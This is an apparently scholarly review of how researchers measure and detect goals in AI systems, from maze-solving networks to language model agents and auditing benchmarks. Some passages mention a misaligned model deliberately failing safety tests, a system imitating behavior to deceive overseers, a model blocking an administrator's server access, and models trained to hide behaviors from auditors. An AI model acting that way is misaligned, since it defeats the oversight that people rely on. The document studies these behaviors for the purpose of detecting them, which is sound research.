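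*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that in pure conversation there is little distinction between what a model does and what it says, and suggests studying software agents instead, since their actions can contradict their words. It also explains why the intentional stance works better for animals than for language models. An observer can usually assume that a dog wants food and infer from its behavior where it thinks the food is, but a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain.

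The score also depends on which situations the observer samples. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment. For the same reason, a score from CoinRun's training levels couldn't show whether the agent was pursuing the coin or just moving right. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behavior after deliberate changes to the environment might separate true goals from spurious ones, but they leave this to future work.

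Their general reply is that the score measures the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides. A low score may mean that nobody measured what the system's goal is about. This is reasonable, but accepting it means abandoning part of the behavioral account, because if a system can have a goal that the score misses, having a goal isn't the same as having a high score.

### Ability and willingness

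A system can also get a low score because it tries to reach its goal and fails. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. They compare a model's performance with what it could have achieved by using its abilities fully:

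goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (full-ability performance − random performance)

Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices would give 15 cm, full use of its abilities would give 18 cm, and it builds 17 cm. Its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it gains 2 of the 3 cm it could have gained over random choices. A weak model can score 1 if it makes full use of its abilities.

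Everitt and colleagues estimated each model's full ability by testing the parts of a task separately. The models could measure blocks any number of times, but each measurement contained random error. The researchers had each model estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it always measured that accurately. Every model measured less often when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably take several measurements of each block, but it took only one of each and built a worse tower than it could have.

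Everitt and colleagues ran these tests in March and April 2025, so the individual scores are weak evidence about current models. But the models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests the method measured a fairly stable trait. Models performed better when told to "really go for it", but still below their full ability.

Everitt and colleagues' method measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions. They acknowledge that training may have given models other aims, such as keeping answers short. A model that stops measuring early might therefore be weakly committed to building the tower or fully committed to brevity. The method also estimates the model's ability from its behavior. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, warn that a system with misaligned goals could fail a safety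 test on purpose if failing served those goals. If a model did this while experimenters tested it on the parts of a task, they would underestimate its ability and so overestimate its willingness to use that ability.

Arghal and colleagues also found behavior that is hard to classify. They had a language model walk through grids to a goal square, sometimes past a key that opened nothing. When two routes were equally short and one contained the key, the model picked it up 67% of the time. An observer who looks only at the goal square would conclude that the agent was occasionally distracted, while one who also looks at the key would find some evidence of a second goal.

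### Four choices before the measurement

On the observer-relative account, whether a system has a goal depends on choices made by whoever describes it. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defends a version of this view. It takes agency to be a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and argues that each of agency's four components requires a prior choice. These choices make up a reference frame.

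The observer must choose a boundary between the system and its surroundings. For a trained network, the boundary could enclose the whole network and its random number generator, or only the last few layers.

The observer must also decide what counts as the source of an action. A wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it doesn't seem to be the source of its fall, but methods for identifying sources depend on which variables the observer includes. In an appendix, MacDermott and colleagues give the example of an earlier method for discovering agents. It finds an agent in a diagram of the mouse and the cheese if some of the variables are labeled "mechanisms", but not if the diagram shows essentially the same situation without those variables.

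The observer's most important choice here is which goals to count. Abel and colleagues point out that one can say a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees has the goal of doing so. A rock could have the goal of rolling down a hill, or of convincing everyone who sees it that it is a rock. To dismiss these goals as meaningless, the observer needs a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction. The behavior doesn't supply that principle, since it is consistent even with a reward of zero everywhere.

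Finally, the observer chooses what counts as adapting. A policy that turns the heating on when it is cold and off when it is warm changes its output when its input changes, so it seems adaptive. But the policy's rule stays fixed, so an observer looking for changes in the rule will say that it never adapts.

The argument about boundaries is weaker than the others. Drawing a different boundary may change which system the question is about, just as a question about a hand differs from a question about a person. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their case doesn't depend on boundaries alone.

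### Missing cheese and black holes

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) go further in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure. In their view, a score describes only how a system relates to the framework someone uses to model it. They challenge the mouse measure directly with some of their examples.

In one case, there is no cheese, so no strategy is better than any other, and a mouse searching for cheese looks the same as one wandering about. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that a system scores 0 for any goal it can't affect. Rajcic and Søgaard respond that since 0 is also the highest possible score in this case, all behaviors are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. That is true but isn't a problem for the measure, because a score of 0 means that the behavior provides no evidence for the goal. The real difficulty,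 which Scheffler raised with his example of the cat at the empty mousehole, is that the mouse may well want cheese and the measure can't detect it.

In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that whether this mouse is goal-directed depends on how one formalizes the situation. If the goal concerns only where the mouse ends up, the definition gives a clear score of 0, because every policy does equally well and the most random one is a coin toss. If the observer also records the route, the mouse can score above 0 for preferring the left. They are right that the choice of variables matters, but once someone has chosen them, the definition determines the score.

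The point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece or any piece, and may want to eat it now or secure it for later. A tennis player may want to win, or to win by a certain margin. An experimenter can separate any two of these goals with a suitable test, but finer distinctions are always possible, and no measure determines where to stop. The question of how finely to specify a goal also arises, with higher stakes, when a language model blocks an administrator's access to its server.

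Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it has to work out whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. What counts as a good move then depends on each mouse's beliefs about the other, and the calculations quickly become impractical. This seriously limits attempts to measure AI systems that work in groups, but a quantity that is hard to calculate can still be objective.

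They concede that such measures can be useful if people state their assumptions and apply the measures in suitable settings. This concession resolves much of the practical disagreement but leaves open whether a result that depends on a frame can still be a fact about the system.

### Whether dependence on a frame makes goals arbitrary

Velocity depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger who walks forward at 5 km/h in a train moving at 100 km/h has a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the track. Once someone has named the frame, anyone who measures her speed will get the same number, so it isn't a matter of opinion.

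Maximum entropy goal-directedness works in a similar way. Suppose a thermostat is stuck on "heat" in a room that is too cold half the time and too warm the other half. If its goal is assumed to be a comfortable room, it takes the right action half the time. A coin toss predicts its actions as well as that goal does, so it scores 0, while a working thermostat scores 0.69. An observer can find another goal for which the broken thermostat also scores 0.69, such as making the room hotter, but its score for comfort is still 0. Some behavior scores low even after a search for the goal that fits it best. In CliffWorld, agents that moved almost entirely at random scored close to 0 for the best goal the search could find.

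The comparison with velocity is limited because nobody has a general rule for converting goals, whereas adding 100 converts the passenger's speed from one frame to the other. In one limited case, MacDermott and colleagues prove that an agent's score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's outcome, provided the agent affects that outcome only through tomorrow's state. No such relation connects the maze network's score for cheese with its score for the corner.

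Abel and colleagues call the observer's choices arbitrary, but their examples mainly show that the observer has to make them. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical, that they have no formal proof, and that it is unclear which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They suggest that predictive or explanatory power might provide such a principle.

The lack of a rule matters if the results have consequences. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a test proposed by Chiappetta and Mahari that grades an AI system's "purpose", partly by how well it sticks to a goal when someone tries to redirect it. The grades would serve as thresholds for managing risk. Purely reactive systems with no representation of a goal get the lowest grade. AlphaGo's move-picking network might get this grade because it only reacts to the board, though Orseau and colleagues use it as an example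 of a system that is very natural to describe as having goals.

Dennett answers that usefulness for prediction is evidence of something real. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) says that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than a complete list, whether or not anyone has thought of it. His example is a picture of 900 dots that form black and white bars, with some dots the wrong color. "Bars, with these exceptions" is shorter than a list of all the dots, so the bars are real. They would be just as real if creatures with different eyes never noticed them. He calls this view mild realism and contrasts it with the view that such patterns exist only for those who see them.

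Under mild realism, goals are not mere inventions, but a system can have several at once. Dennett imagines two people betting on the next dot in a series. Jones uses a simple pattern and accepts many errors, while Brown uses a complicated one and makes fewer. Both get rich, and Dennett holds that there may be no grounds for calling one right and the other wrong. Millhouse (2021) finds it unclear how realist this position is and proposes a stricter test, under which a system really has a pattern only if a short program can translate the system's physical states into the pattern.

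Suppose two people bet on where the maze network will go during training, one on the cheese and the other on the corner. Both would win nearly every time, so both patterns are real by Dennett's standard. When the engineer moves the cheese away from the corner, one of them starts to lose, but she could not have predicted which one from their earlier winnings.

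## Looking for goals inside the network

The engineer can tell some of a network's possible goals apart by moving the cheese, but could also look for a goal inside the network. The 1943 paper left inner organization to functional study. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, disagree about whether studying a network's internals can show what its goal consists in or only helps to predict its behavior.

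### Two programs with the same behavior

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, argued that goal-directedness should depend only on behavior. Shimi reasoned that people want to know whether a system is goal-directed because this helps them predict whether it will be safe and whether it will perform well enough to compete with other systems. On this view, both depend only on what the system does. If goal-directedness depended on anything else, two equally safe and competitive systems could differ in how goal-directed they are.

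Critics replied that this doesn't follow. A bridge's collapse is behavior, but the cause may be a crack in the steel, and nobody defines a crack by whether the bridge collapses. Goal-directedness might likewise be an internal state that causes dangerous behavior. One critic compared it to anger. Knowing that someone is angry helps predict whether he will start a fight, even though an equally angry person might be too tired to fight. People can also pretend to be angry, which is hard to explain if anger is just a kind of behavior.

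Shimi conceded that the argument probably failed, but still held that two systems with the same behavior should count as equally goal-directed. Shimi used "behavior" to mean what a system would do in every possible situation, which no one can observe.

A simple example resolves much of this disagreement. One program, a planner, steers a mouse by finding the cheese in a picture of the maze, searching for the shortest path to it and outputting the first move. Another program looks up the move in a table with an entry for every possible picture. If every entry matches the planner's move, the mouse moves the same way in every maze under either program, so no one can tell from its behavior which one is steering it. Saying that only the planner has a goal doesn't change what either program will do, but the distinction matters to someone who wants to modify them. To send the mouse after a key instead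 of the cheese, she might change one line of the planner, but she would have to rewrite most of the table.

Now suppose the table covers only the pictures from the engineer's tests, and the program outputs "up" for everything else. It passes every test that the planner passes, then fails in most new mazes. These failures are predictable from the code but not from the test results.

Engineers can't test a network on every possible maze. If each of 100 squares can be either wall or open, there are about 10³⁰ layouts. A network with a few million parameters can't store a table of solutions to all of them, so if it solves mazes it wasn't trained on, it must use some method that takes less space.

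*Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* calls a system mechanistically goal-directed if one can separate it into a goal and an optimization process that pursues the goal. It points out that a program could solve mazes with good rules of thumb or with a systematic search, so the same behavior can come from different mechanisms. Shimi replied that the two programs would behave the same only in the mazes somebody had tried. That seems right, and it is why the mechanism is useful evidence about how a program will behave in the other mazes.

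In a later restatement, *Goal-Directedness and Behavior, Redux*, Shimi agreed that checking whether a system is goal-directed probably requires knowing its structure. Shimi still wanted researchers to work out which behaviors they expect from goal-directed systems, since even a structural definition would restrict how a system can behave. A commenter objected that a goal-directed system could temporarily imitate any behavior to deceive people. Shimi replied that the system would eventually have to act on its goal to achieve it. But by then it might be too late to stop the system, which gives engineers another reason to examine its internals.

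### What it takes to represent a goal

On a representational account, a system has a goal only if it carries an internal state that stands for the goal and guides action. Abel and Ho (2026) say in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that such a state directs behavior towards actions likely to achieve the goal, and that it combines with other goals and with knowledge. For example, someone who wants to run the Boston marathon without getting injured will still train, but will lengthen her runs gradually. If she learns that stretching prevents injuries, she will start to stretch. Abel and Ho don't offer these properties as necessary and sufficient conditions for having a goal.

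Combining goals is different from combining behaviors. In one example, a rat wants a big cheese and a small blue one, so it detours to collect the blue one. Another rat wants the big cheese and a small pink one, so it takes a different detour. Averaging the two routes might send a rat straight to the big cheese, past both small ones. A rat that combines the goals will instead plan a route that collects all three.

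Psychologists look for goal representations by changing the outcome of a behavior. If they move the water in a maze and a rat stops going to where the water used to be, they take this as evidence of a goal rather than a habit. By this standard, the simulated mouse was acting out of habit when it still ran to the top right corner after the cheese was gone, but its goal could have been the corner itself. To test this, researchers would have to make the corner worthless to the mouse, and it is unclear how they could do that.

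Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that inspection can identify goals. They point out that different systems can pursue cheese through very different mechanisms, and even a single system may use several. A detector trained on some networks may therefore miss the same goal in others. This is a serious problem for building a universal goal detector, but less so for understanding one particular network.

Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that a goal can lie partly in the environment. A mouse might learn to search for cheese while being aware only of searching for something yellow, so inspecting its brain would reveal "yellow" and not "cheese". This shows that internals alone may not determine what to call a goal. But finding "yellow" would be more useful for prediction, because it would suggest that the mouse might run to a yellow gem.

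### Classifying weights and activations

To test whether goals can be read from a network's internals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks that involved separating two groups of points. They then trained linear and non-linear classifiers to tell from a network's raw weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which task it had learned. Both kinds of classifier performed at chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded.

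However, a network's weights determine everything it does, so they must contain whatever distinguishes its behavior on the two tasks. Someone could probably identify the task by running the network on a few points from each and checking which ones it sorted correctly. The information was therefore in the weights, but the classifiers couldn't extract it. Raw weights are hard to compare because many different lists of weights can produce the same behavior. For example, if a network has ten interchangeable internal units, the units and their connections can be arranged in 3,628,800 orders without changing any output.

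The experiment is reasonable evidence against reading goals directly from raw weights, but much weaker evidence about agents. A network that sorts points doesn't act on an environment or adjust its actions to reach an outcome, so its task is a goal only in a loose sense.

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, classified activations instead, which are the numbers a network computes while processing an input. Their measure compares two ways of generating a policy. One is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that does well on it, and the other is to pick a policy at random. If a classifier gives a probability p that a policy came from a reward function, the policy's goal-directedness is p / (1 − p). A probability of 0.8 gives a score of 4, and 0.5 gives a score of 1. Xu and Rivera also compare ordinary reward functions with sparse ones,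 which reward only a few states and so may require an agent to plan further ahead.

To apply this to language models, the researchers trained copies of Llama 2 on math problems. Some copies received feedback on every token (a word or part of a word), while others received feedback on only one randomly chosen token. A classifier learned to use the copies' activations to distinguish the two kinds. It also worked on models trained on a different set of math problems, and it correctly placed models with feedback on ten tokens between the other two kinds.

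This shows that training leaves traces that a classifier can recognize in new models. But the classifier learned to identify a training method, not a goal, and all the models were learning to predict the solutions to math problems. The classifier may simply have detected how much feedback the models received. In another experiment, Xu and Rivera altered policies for a taxi game so that the taxi got stuck in loops, and their classifiers still rated these policies about as goal-directed as the originals. Xu and Rivera describe their evidence as preliminary.

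### The map in a language model

Arghal and colleagues examined GPT-OSS-20B, the open-weight OpenAI model used in their grid experiments. They trained probes, small classifiers that read a given piece of information from a network's internal activity, to identify each square as the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. Using activity from just before the model began to reason about its next move, the best probes classified about 75% of squares correctly. Even on the largest grids, their best estimate of the goal's location was off by less than two squares on average.

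The researchers then checked whether the model's moves were optimal on the decoded map. On average, 82.5% were. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9% were optimal on the decoded map. If the map shows what the model believed, more than half of its mistakes were sensible attempts to reach the goal using a false map. A purely behavioral test would have counted these moves as evidence that the model did not have the goal.

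But the errors in the map may come from the probe rather than the model. Averaged over the same grid sizes, about 87% of the model's moves were optimal on the real grid, which is more than on the decoded map. This suggests the model had information the probe failed to extract. Also, with only four possible moves, an inaccurate map would make some mistakes look correct by chance. The 57.9% figure would be more convincing if the decoded maps explained more of the model's mistakes than random maps with the same number of errors.

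A map decoded from the network also shows only what the observer chose to look for, just as a behavioral measure depends on which variables the observer chose. In grids with a useless key and no door, the model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. The probes had no category for keys, so they couldn't have revealed this tendency.

Finding the goal's location encoded in a network doesn't show that the goal drives the network's actions. The prompt includes the location, so it would be surprising if the network kept no trace of it. A model trained to avoid the goal square would need the same information, and a model that moved at random might carry it without using it. Testing whether the model uses the information requires changing it and seeing whether the actions change accordingly. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence*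 also recommends interventions to distinguish the mere appearance of goals from mechanisms that store them.

Arghal and colleagues tried this by replacing some of the model's activations with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else, using pairs of grids that required different moves. Replacing activations in a single layer, one of the successive stages of the network's computation, didn't change the model's move in any of 456 attempts. Replacing them in every layer at once always changed it. This shows that the activations matter, but replacing so many of them is close to giving the model a different grid, so the result doesn't identify a particular state that represents the goal.

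### Moving the cheese inside the network

An earlier experiment on a much smaller network succeeded with narrower edits. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied one of the maze networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained. In this network's training mazes, the cheese was always somewhere in the top right 5-by-5 block of squares.

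Mini and colleagues first observed the network's behavior in about 5,000 mazes where the mouse it controlled had to choose between the cheese and the corner. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using only three distances, including the one from the cheese to the corner, the researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese. The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for how many steps away it was. They concluded that the network had more than one goal and that the situation determined which one it pursued.

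About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. The researchers found 11 channels in which high values marked the location of the cheese. To test whether the network used these channels, they replaced the values with those from another maze. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affected the mouse's moves mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

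The researchers could also steer the mouse by setting just one of the 32,768 activations at this stage to a high value, which often sent it to the corresponding part of the maze even when the real cheese was somewhere else. This is causal evidence, which decoding a map can't provide. But some locations hardly attracted the mouse, and moving the real cheese worked better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

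It is less clear whether the researchers found the goal itself. Their edit made the network act as if the cheese were somewhere else, so it seems to have changed something like a belief about the cheese's location. The same edit would send a mouse that avoided cheese away from that new location. Cheese is a goal for this network because of how its later layers turn the location into moves, which can't be learned from the 11 channels alone. The ambiguity between goals and beliefs reappears inside the network, although interventions offer more ways to investigate it.

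Other edits came closer to changing what the network pursued. The researchers computed how the activations differed between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it, then subtracted this difference while the network was running. The mouse became much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference didn't make it more likely to go there. A similar edit for the corner attracted the mouse when added, but didn't keep it away when subtracted. Using both successful edits together produced both effects. This is a modest sign that the network's goals can combine, but the failed edits show that they can't always be adjusted in both directions. Even the cheese edit may often have worked by stopping the network from detecting the cheese.

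### Auditing models with hidden behaviors

Mini and colleagues knew which goals to look for because they could see the cheese and knew where it had been during training. An auditor of a language model may not know what to look for. *AuditBench* (2026) compares tools for this harder task on language models that researchers trained to have hidden behaviors. Further training made the models unlikely to disclose those behaviors.

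The most successful tools were black-box tools with extra structure to help the auditor use them. Black-box tools use only a model's inputs and outputs. Tools that gave access to a model's internals helped with some models. For one group of models that had learned their hidden behaviors from synthetic documents, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference for models trained on example conversations.

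How a model acquired its behavior also affected how easy it was to audit. Average success across all tools ranged from 51.3% for the easiest group to 22.2% for the hardest. Having a model continue text worked especially well if it had learned its behavior from documents, since text continuation matches the format of that training. Someone who knows how a model was trained may therefore find its hidden behavior more easily without examining its activations. An audit that provides both the training data and the internals can't show how much the internals help unless it also tests them separately.

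These results suggest that access to internals doesn't automatically give auditors an advantage. But a hidden behavior isn't necessarily a goal, and some of the behaviors in *AuditBench*, such as flattery, appeared in the models' ordinary responses. Black-box tools would have more trouble detecting a goal that affected a model's behavior only in situations the auditor never thought to create.
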